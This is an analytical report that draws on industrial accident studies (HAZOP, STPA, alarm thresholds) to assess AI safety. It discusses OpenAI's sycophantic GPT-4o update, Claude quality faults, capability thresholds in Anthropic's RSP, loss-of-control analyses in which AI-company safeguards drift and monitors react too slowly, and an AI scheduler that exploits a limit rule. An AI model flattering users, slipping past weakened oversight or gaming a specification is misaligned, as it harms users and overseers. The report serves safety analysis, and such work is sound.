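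HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses 34 incidents involving control systems, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown by primary cause. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents (15 of 34). Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

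When a specification is inadequate, every reading can stay normal during a failure. Trevor Kletz gives an example in *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?* A plant that relied on its water supply for firefighting had a low-pressure alarm so that the staff would know when to switch to another source. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The alarm could detect low pressure, as specified, but the staff needed to know whether they had any water.

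A bad specification can also lead to an accident that sets off many alarms, and a stuck thermometer can keep the readings normal even if the specification is sound. The share of accidents without a threshold crossing could therefore be higher or lower than 44%. HSE published these incidents as case studies to raise awareness, so they may not be typical. It has not changed the analysis since 1995.

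CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) reports 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between 1980 and 2001, found in a search of more than 40 sources. Of these, 48 killed a total of 108 people. CSB's *Status Change Summary* adds that more than half of the incidents involved chemicals that existing federal safety rules did not cover.

This gap in the rules resembles the problem with separate limits, because the rules relied on a rating of each substance by itself. They listed reactive chemicals with an instability rating of 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4. But as the CSB points out, the danger also depends on temperature, pressure, quantity and whatever else is in the vessel. Two substances with low ratings can be dangerous together, as acid and bleach are.

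The CSB's count of 167 incidents doesn't include instrument readings either. A runaway reaction heats its vessel, so the temperature probably passed a limit in many of these incidents, but nobody has worked out how often that happened early enough to help.

The most recent count, Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, analyses 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly involving spacecraft, rockets and aircraft. In 47 of them the software produced a wrong output, and in the other eight it stopped or fell badly behind. Engineers often guard against a stopped computer with a watchdog timer, which acts if no output arrives within a set time but does not respond to a wrong output that arrives on time.

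Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 22 of the 55 incidents. Most of these involved situations that nobody had written a requirement for, such as an F-22 fighter crossing the International Date Line. She says one could argue that in all 55 incidents the software did exactly what it was programmed to do.

Perrow thought that normal accidents may be very rare, but he based this on judgement rather than a count. His category also excludes accidents in which every part worked, as Dulac and colleagues note, and includes accidents that set off many alarms.

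### What the counts leave open

These studies suggest that many accidents begin with a decision made before the equipment ran, and that comparing readings with limits is a poor way to check such decisions. None of the studies shows how often the readings in such accidents stay normal until it is too late.

Well-known cases suggest that accidents meeting the full definition are uncommon. Griesheim and the Mars Polar Lander probably qualify, but Huddersfield, Davis-Besse and Warsaw do not, because in each of them something crossed a limit early enough for people to act. These cases are not a random sample. If anything, they overrepresent accidents in which the instruments looked normal, because writers are more likely to retell a surprising accident.

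Researchers could count these accidents directly by taking 100 thoroughly investigated accidents with good instrument records and checking whether any reading in each left its limits in time. If no reading did so in ten of them, the true share would probably lie between 5% and 18%, assuming the researchers had chosen the accidents at random. That range would be narrow enough to show whether such accidents are rare or common.

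### Airliners with flight envelope protection

Limits do prevent some kinds of accident, and the data on this are unusually good for airliners. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, introduced flight envelope protection to airliners. Its computers stop pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall, for example. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) calls airliners with this protection generation 4. Generation 3, which dates from 1980, has electronic displays and computerised navigation but not the same protection.

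Over the whole record to the end of 2025, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. (Airbus counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures anyone.) The next table gives the rates per million flights for the last ten years.

| Type of accident | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0 |
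| Fatal, flown into the ground under control | 0.01 | 0 |
| Fatal, all types | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair, all types | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The zero in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance. Generation 4 aircraft have made more than 293 million flights, about 21 million of them in 2025, so 100 million is a cautious estimate for the last ten years. At generation 3's rate, that many flights would lead to six fatal loss-of-control accidents on average, and the probability of none would be e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400.

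The generations differ in more than envelope protection, though. Generation 3 aircraft flew through the 1980s and 1990s, when accident rates were higher throughout the industry, so the 91% figure overstates the effect of envelope protection. Airbus itself attributes some of the long-term improvement to regulation, training and safety culture. The ten-year figures avoid most of this problem, but the two fleets may still differ in age, routes and airlines.

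Generation 4 also does better in accidents that envelope protection is not mainly meant to prevent. Its rate of fatal runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, is 60% lower than generation 3's. If whatever reduced the excursions also reduced loss of control by 60%, we would expect 40 loss-of-control accidents in generation 4 for every 100 in generation 3, over the same number of flights. The actual figure is 9, so on that assumption envelope protection prevented 31 of the 40, or 78%. This estimate is crude because newer systems that help pilots manage speed and height also prevent some excursions, so the background improvement may have been less than 60%.

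Airbus has an interest in the comparison. Its aircraft made 79% of the generation 4 flights in 2025, while the Boeing 737, the A320's main competitor, counts as generation 3 even in its newest version. The loss-of-control category also excludes accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so it could miss some that the automation caused. Prokop's list includes a 2008 Qantas flight on which an Airbus A330 pitched down after false sensor signals, seriously injuring 12 people. The figures also leave out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people after a loss of engine thrust, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

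Even so, it would be hard to explain away the whole difference. Envelope protection works well here partly because engineers know what to limit. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The stall speed depends on the aircraft's weight and how tightly it is turning, but the stall angle varies much less. A limit on the angle is therefore close to the ideal case, in which a variable becomes dangerous at a fixed value.

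Runway overruns are harder, because the danger depends on speed, position and runway condition together, as it did at Warsaw. Airbus now offers a system that continuously compares the aircraft's energy and expected stopping performance with the runway. In 2025, 18% of the world's airliners had it.

### Was the danger knowable?

Analysis can find a hazard in advance only if somebody could have known about it. According to OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004), in more than 90% of the reactive incidents the CSB studied, the information needed to prevent the accident was already documented and publicly available. If so, Seveso was an exception, because nobody knew about the weak reaction at 180 °C.

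Prokop asked a similar question about software and classed nine of the 55 incidents, or 16%, as "unknown-unknowns", which the project could not reasonably have foreseen. She warns that this judgement is highly subjective, and some of the nine are debatable. They include the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software responded to a faulty sensor and 346 people died. But safety analysts routinely ask what a program will do if a sensor fails. The nine also include the 2012 crash of a Tupolev Tu-204 airliner, in which unanticipated landing conditions combined with features of the aircraft's design. The danger of that kind of combination was already known from the Warsaw accident 19 years earlier.

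However, "publicly available" information may be one paragraph in a handbook that nobody at the plant had opened, among thousands of warnings that turned out not to matter there. The two figures suggest that most of these accidents were preventable in principle, but whether an ordinary team would have found the danger depends on the method the team used.

### How a HAZOP works

Most chemical companies use HAZOP, which dates from the early 1960s and has its own international standard. A team of engineers and operators usually proceeds as follows:

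1. They divide the plant into sections and state what each one is supposed to do.
2. They combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late" with quantities such as flow and temperature. Each combination describes a deviation, for example "no flow of cooling water".
3. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would happen next and which safeguards exist.
4. If the safeguards seem inadequate, they record an action for somebody to carry out.

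A HAZOP team can consider any deviation, even one the plant has no instrument to measure. "No stirring" is an obvious deviation for a reactor, and a team that traced its consequences at Griesheim should have identified the danger of unreacted material. HAZOP can therefore find some accidents in which no threshold would be crossed.

HAZOP's main weakness is its assumption that a system is safe as long as it does what its designers intended, which Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*. Under that assumption, a trip that closes a vent when the liquid level is high, as at Moerdijk, would count as safe because it does what its designers intended.

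*Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry* (Chahal and Mohammed, 2019) describes a similar conflict at a terminal that loaded liquefied natural gas onto ships. In an emergency, valves near the ship closed within five seconds. This could cause a pressure surge in the loading pipes, so another valve opened to let liquid escape into a drum. During one emergency shutdown, the drum filled almost at once. The drum's high-level protection then closed the valves leading to it, which cut off the escape route. Both protective functions worked as designed, and the HAZOP had not identified the conflict.

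Chahal and Mohammed, who work for the engineering company Fluor, say that a conventional HAZOP could not have found it. That seems too strong, because "more level" in the drum is an ordinary deviation and the team could have asked what else would happen when the safeguard acted. But Chahal and Mohammed also describe pressures that make such questions less likely. Companies usually hold the HAZOP when the design is nearly finished, and contractors' payments can depend on completing it. Teams recommend many extra alarms because the alarms seem good to have, and other engineers later delete most of them.

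### The fertiliser plant

Leveson regards a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues as the most scientific comparison of HAZOP and STPA. The study examined the system that removes carbon dioxide from gas at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, an experienced HAZOP team analysed this system and independent reviewers checked the results. The team produced 436 actions.

The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was a missing requirement about the methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane. When the methanator tripped, a valve needed to cut off the seal gas, which prevents leaks around a rotating shaft. None of the 436 actions included this requirement.

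A second team then applied STPA, using only information from before the start-up. Its members were experts in the method, but they knew less about the plant than the HAZOP team did, and nobody had told them about the fire. They found the missing requirement. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

This is better evidence than most comparisons, because the system had a real flaw and neither team knew about it. But the researchers studied a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something important, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA. A fairer trial would also include plants where the HAZOP had found the serious flaws, to see whether STPA would find them too.

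The study also tested STPA on only one incident at one plant. If STPA found half of the flaws that HAZOP misses, it would have had an even chance of succeeding in this test. One of the researchers was John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, which is a good reason for people with no stake in either method to repeat the study. It would also help to know how many recommendations the STPA team made, since the right one might go unnoticed in a long list.

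### A trial on container carriers

Heikkilä and colleagues, at a Finnish research institute, compared STPA and HAZOP on a design for driverless vehicles that move shipping containers around a port. The vehicles would share the roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, and both analyses took a similar amount of time.

The two teams found mostly the same scenarios. Many of the dangers involved commands that came late or in the wrong order, and HAZOP's guide words cover these almost as directly as STPA's four types of unsafe control action do. The researchers still saw some advantages in STPA, which made the analysts state the context in which a command would be dangerous and consider whether the controller would learn that a vehicle had carried out the command.

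This trial was weaker than the one at the fertiliser plant. The teams exchanged some ideas at the start, and the researchers judged the methods mainly by their own experience of using them. The vehicles were only a concept, so there was no accident record to check which team had found the dangers that mattered. Only one of the three people using STPA had used it before. Leveson complains that many published comparisons have this problem and often involve very simple systems.

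Neither trial was a good test of what STPA misses. At the fertiliser plant, the flaw that mattered was one HAZOP had overlooked, and in the Finnish trial nobody knew of a flaw in advance. Leveson acknowledges that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

### Do different analysts get the same results?

One criticism of STPA is that its results depend heavily on who does the analysis. In his thesis, written before the handbook, Thomas conceded that people had applied STPA in an "ad-hoc" way "with no rigorous procedures". To fix this, he proposed a full table of situations, like the 1,296-entry table for the train door.

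This makes the later work more consistent, but analysts still have to choose the variables. If they forget to include whether someone is standing in a train's doorway, the table will look complete but omit the danger. HAZOP has a similar weakness, since each team selects its own guide words.

An experiment could estimate how many hazards analysis misses. Suppose two teams independently analyse the same system. The first finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has therefore found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60% of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so both have missed about four.

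Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find. Some are much harder to find than others, and both teams will tend to miss the same ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher than the estimate. At Moerdijk, two teams who both believed that ethylbenzene was inert could have agreed on every item and both missed the reaction.

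### Working without probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities, and Leveson instead defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. This makes it hard to compare two plants or decide which of two expensive improvements to buy first.

Chahal and Mohammed expect this to slow the adoption of STPA. Many engineers in the process industry trust models based on equipment reliability, and regulators and other assessors require safety assessments to follow established standards. Persuading them to accept a new method will take time.

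Many companies use a risk matrix, a grid that combines the likelihood of an accident with its severity. Chahal and Mohammed say that these grids perform poorly for catastrophic but rare events, where a reliable ranking would be most valuable. A company could also use STPA to look for dangerous interactions, then estimate probabilities for those that depend on equipment failures, for which it has data.

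### No proof of completeness

Nobody can prove that STPA has found every hazard. Dulac and colleagues reply that engineers can guard against whole classes of accident without predicting each one, a point they illustrated with lifeboats.

This is a good reply for engineers designing a plant, but it is less helpful to someone who must decide whether a finished plant is safe. If an STPA team finds no further problems, that is evidence of safety only to the extent that the team would have found any that existed. To estimate how likely that is, researchers would need to try STPA on many systems with known flaws and count the flaws missed as well as those found.

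## AI systems that passed their checks and still went wrong

AI companies also have to decide whether a finished system is safe when their tests have found nothing wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after the new version had done well in tests and in a trial with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users.

### The GPT-4o update

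OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model's sycophancy included harmful behaviour as well as praise. It confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI treats this as a safety concern because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

The cause lay in training, where a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

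Some invented numbers show how this could happen. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 6.6. Suppose three separate changes each lower the primary signal's weight by four percentage points. One or two of these changes would leave the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead, 6.96 to 6.72.

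The combined model did generally well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, and the small number of users in the trial seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, discourages flattery.

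The user trial may have been worse than no evidence, because people often like flattery and their approval can rise as the problem gets worse, much as the overcooled reactor's thermometer reading made it look safer. OpenAI's trials also rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for getting good ones.

Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had to weigh this unease against the good results, and it released the update because the trial users liked it. It now says this was the wrong decision.

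OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear from users' reactions and internal signals, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give feedback. It also decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when the measurements look good. This last change could help the most, because uneasy testers might notice problems other than flattery that nobody has thought to measure. It will also cause false alarms, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

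### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

In August and September 2025, users complained that answers from Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic found three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they had at first looked like normal variation.

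*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that one fault affected "a small percentage" of requests to one model for almost a month. A fault like that barely changes the average success rate. Suppose it affects 2% of requests and cuts the model's success rate on them from 80% to 40%, so that the affected users see it fail three times as often. The overall rate falls by only 0.8 points, to 79.2%, which is less than the 1.3 points by which chance alone typically shifts the result of a 1,000-task test.

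Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the tool did by default. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which seemed a fair exchange. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
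- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have done this once per session, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and programs, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of tests later included one on which scores fell by 3%.

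The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a vague general decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic says specific examples sent in by users helped it find the causes.

The next table applies the three questions from the start of this report. "In time" means before the fault reached users.

| Case | Was the harmful quantity monitored? | Did a reading leave its limits in time? | Did any part fail to meet its specification? |
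|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | No, no release test measured flattery | No, though some testers were uneasy | No known fault in the training, but the model departed from the Model Spec |
| Claude, 2025 | Unclear | Apparently not | Yes, three faults |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Yes | No, Anthropic accepted the small decline | No |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Only partly; the bug arose only after a long idle period | No | Yes, a software bug |
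| Claude Code, short answers | Only partly; the first tests were too narrow | No | No |

All five resemble accidents in which no safety limit was crossed, except that the companies could undo the changes. They could not undo the harm already done, which in the Claude cases was mostly poor work and wasted time. A more serious lapse came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that one of its biological safeguards had been missing from an internal service for eleven months.

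### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A company cannot wait for users' complaints to learn that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Many companies therefore use capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and these policies have influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

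Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind.

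These thresholds rest on fewer measurements than a pressure or temperature limit does. The engineers of our first reactor could calculate where to set the trip because they had a measured failure point and knew the heating rate and response time. Nobody has measured how capable a model must be before a catastrophe follows, and nobody could run such a test. Nor does anyone know how much one model can improve on the last.

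A threshold such as CB-2 is also defined in words rather than by a number, so people must judge whether the evidence fits it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its early policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, but it dropped this in 2024, explaining that the science of testing models was too immature to set the buffer's size.

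### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is for everyone, while Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is for approved organisations. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on demanding scientific exercises, and graders scored their reports. No report on any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. But the new model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of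 judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody has said what higher number would have changed it. Neither the 3 out of 10 nor the 15 days has a declared limit. He expects some future model to bring a sudden jump, and he is not convinced that this method will catch it in advance.

A jump in a model's completion rate is plausible whenever one weakness causes most attempts at a task to fail. Suppose a project has five steps, and a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of the first four but only 5% of the time at the fifth. It completes the project in about 3% of attempts. If the next model also reaches 90% on the fifth step, the average score per step rises from 73% to 90%, which looks like steady progress, but the completion rate rises to about 59%.

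Anthropic relies partly on a model's weaknesses when judging whether it meets CB-2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, its predecessor in these tests, and had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model from CB-2. This argument is reasonable for one release, but it holds only while the weaknesses remain. In its chapter on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related problem, sudden changes in capability, among the limitations of its analysis.

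The instruments are also imprecise. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that this earlier model probably fell short of CB-2, but points out that the judgement depended heavily on a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If three randomly chosen experts all agree, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 63% of their colleagues would disagree. Meeting the standard that the American nuclear regulator endorses for instrument errors, 95% of cases with 95% confidence, would take 59 experts, all in agreement. These figures treat the judgement as an opinion poll of experts, and Anthropic had other evidence, but three is a small number for such a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the company held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

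An AI system can also improve beyond the range its tests can measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### When the limit itself is in dispute

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, includes a number. A model can cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles and this automation is probably part of the cause. In the policy's example, models normally become nine times as effective in a year, by one measure. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, making them 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

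Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI progress. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly 3. But a speed-up in research need not produce an equal speed-up in progress. Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold in July 2026. Under the new definition, it is not crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but other causes keep the overall pace level. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a dramatic feedback loop, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, and that this has been hard to define.

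That may be a fair clarification, but a company that interprets its own limit has an interest in the answer. Williams and Freund write that under earlier versions of the policy, crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, which gave Anthropic more reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The company removed the implied promise to pause in February 2026, partly because of this incentive. At Kuraray, the documents were unclear about which pressure was the safe limit, but nobody disputed what the pressure was.

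### Why companies still need thresholds

Despite these faults, thresholds have led to action before anyone was harmed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections to keep the model from helping with weapons. Anthropic explains that the model's test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out the danger, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. Its rule requires evidence of safety before the protections can be left off, whereas a pressure alarm sounds only when the pressure exceeds a set limit.

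Thresholds also give outsiders something specific to dispute. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could say which evidence was thin because Anthropic had stated what it was trying to rule out. Mowshowitz thinks these decisions ultimately come down to "vibes", but he adds that most of them are good. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* argues that dangerous ability is harder to define and measure in biology than in cybersecurity. A vague threshold may therefore be the best available in biology.

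A fixed set of tests would be easier to check, but Anthropic abandoned that approach in 2024 because tests chosen in advance can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels before them. Our first reactor had the same arrangement, with an alarm and a trip well below its safe operating limit. Anthropic already does something like this, since it has added biological safeguards to models it judged to be short of CB-2.

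### A hazard analysis of an AI company

Capability tests examine the model, but safety also depends on the people and programs that supervise it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) analyses this wider system in a hypothetical but typical AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The paper assumes the company already has monitoring, human review and restricted access, and examines what dangers remain.

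One of their three methods, STECA, is related to STPA and is used for systems that exist only as a written concept. It checks whether the documents describe complete control loops. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to AI companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws, and found about 50 gaps. For example, the documents mention the power to pause or restrict a system but don't name anyone who holds it. They describe technical restrictions on the AI but not who keeps the underlying rules up to date. One role can expand the use of a model before an audit, but no corresponding role can reduce it.

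These are gaps in what companies have published. A company may well have assigned the jobs internally without saying so.

One unsafe control action identified with STPA was the safety team stopping an AI agent too late, perhaps because an alert is waiting in a queue or the company's decision procedure takes too long. The slow emergency valve had the same problem. If a monitoring system takes 30 minutes to report and the agent can do serious damage in ten, no alert setting will prevent that damage.

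The third method was FRAM, Hollnagel's way of studying how ordinary variations combine. It produced a pattern that Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the access rules so people can get work done. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review procedure stays the same while the amount of AI-written code grows, so each change gets less attention. Each decision is reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures and weaken the safeguards.

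If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes, one in 1,000 gets past all three. Each miss rate could double to 20% without worrying the person in charge of that safeguard, but eight in 1,000 would then get through. Even more would get through if the safeguards had also begun to miss the same changes.

According to the FRAM analysis, the standard of comparison could also shift. As the AI writes more of the company's code and tests, its habits become part of what reviewers regard as normal. Hotelling's T² had the same weakness when the drivers who supplied its data all followed other vehicles too closely.

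Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this work. They used only public documents, had no operating data from any company, and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. FRAM is a method for observing how people really work, which they could not do. It also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so it does not cover an AI that deliberately evades them. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently. The researchers used language models to generate many of the candidate scenarios, and they did not rank the dangers because they had no basis for estimating likelihood or severity.

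It is nevertheless easy to accept their claim that the three methods reveal dangers that tests of the model would miss, since a test cannot show who has the power to switch the model off. But they may not have needed these particular methods. They rejected HAZOP without trying it because it assumes a well-defined process with a clear purpose, yet in the Finnish trial on container carriers it found mostly the same scenarios as STPA.

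An AI company could check for the drift pattern using records it probably already has. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to the rules, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. They propose that companies publish summaries and show the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

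*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, an earlier study by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), offers a tool for such analyses. It provides prompts about how AI could cause each part of a control loop, such as the sensors or the controller's process model, to go wrong. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple loop in a system already in operation, but do not yet fully cover groups of AI agents, AI that changes its own training, or systems with no single controller. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's.

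## Writing safety properties for AI that go beyond limits

Tests show only how an AI system behaved during testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should also provide a mathematical guarantee for safety-critical work.

They illustrate the limits of testing with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble. They would conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but this overstates the evidence. A car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The conclusion would also no longer be justified if conditions changed, for example if other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

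### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal adds a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to work out what an action could do, compares the result with the specification, and produces a proof that other people can check. If it cannot prove that a violation is impossible, it may still be able to prove that the probability of one is below some figure.

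The verifier can check each plan without any information about how the AI produced it. A plan that fails the check never takes effect.

The world model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers who cannot predict how much electricity a city will use tomorrow can enter a range, such as 700 to 900 MW, and the verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which nobody can model precisely.

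They rank specifications from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. At level 2, developers write the specification in ordinary language and an AI interprets it. Level 3 uses hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. Level 6 also uses hand-written rules, but they cover safety comprehensively and take far more effort to write.

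Envelope limits belong at level 3. A rule that a reactor must never exceed 180 °C is easy to write and deals with one danger. But level 3 also allows rules that no set of separate limits can express, so engineers can improve on limits without first defining harm in general.

### Three power lines

Suppose three identical power lines supply a city. Each can carry up to 500 MW, and they share a demand of 900 MW equally, so each carries 300 MW. An AI system schedules their maintenance at the lowest cost it can. It takes one line out of service on a weekday afternoon, and the other two now carry 450 MW each.

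The engineers could give the verifier a limit rule, that every flow is at most 500 MW. In temporal logic, where G means "at every moment", they would write:

G [ flow(i) ≤ 500, for every line i ]

The schedule satisfies this rule. But if lightning then trips one of the two working lines, the other would have to carry all 900 MW, 80% above its limit. Its own protection would disconnect it, and the city would lose power.

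A what-if rule requires that flows would stay within their limits if any one line tripped:

G [ flow(i, if k tripped) ≤ 500, for every working line k and every other working line i ]

Logicians call such a rule counterfactual because it concerns something that has not happened and may never happen. To check it, the verifier removes the working lines from the world model one at a time and recalculates the flows each time. The next table shows the results for the AI's schedule and three alternatives.

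| Demand and working lines | Flow on each line | Flow on each remaining line after a trip | Does it satisfy the limit rule? | Does it satisfy the what-if rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW, three lines | 300 MW | 450 MW | Yes | Yes |
| 900 MW, two lines (the AI's schedule) | 450 MW | 900 MW | Yes | No |
| 480 MW, two lines | 240 MW | 480 MW | Yes | Yes |
| 1,200 MW, three lines | 400 MW | 600 MW | Yes | No |

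Only the what-if rule forbids the AI's schedule. It still allows maintenance at night, if demand falls below 500 MW.

The engineers could get the same result here by lowering the limit to 333 MW per line when three lines are working and 250 MW when two are. This works because the lines are identical. In a real grid, power spreads unevenly over the remaining lines when one trips, so operators have to simulate each case. A grid with 1,000 components needs 1,000 simulations to cover every single loss, and 499,500 to cover every pair.

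Grid operators already use such a rule. The European Union's 2017 guideline on operating transmission systems calls it the (N-1) criterion. After any one event on an agreed list, such as the loss of a line, the rest of the grid must be able to keep running within its limits. The AI's schedule creates what the guideline calls an "alert state", in which everything is within limits but the operators could not keep it there after one of the listed events. The guideline takes remedies into account, so the schedule might be acceptable if a power station in the city could supply the missing 400 MW before the last line overheated.

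An AI scheduler needs the what-if rule more than a human planner does. An experienced planner might avoid the two-line schedule without being told to, but a program that searches for the cheapest permitted schedule will choose it whenever it is the cheapest. Spare capacity costs money, so the cheapest schedules will often have the least of it. Even if only 1% of the permitted schedules are dangerous, the program could pick one every day. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that normally goes along with safety may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

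### What the accidents require of a specification

The what-if rule suits a grid, where engineers know which losses to consider. Other accidents call for other kinds of rule.

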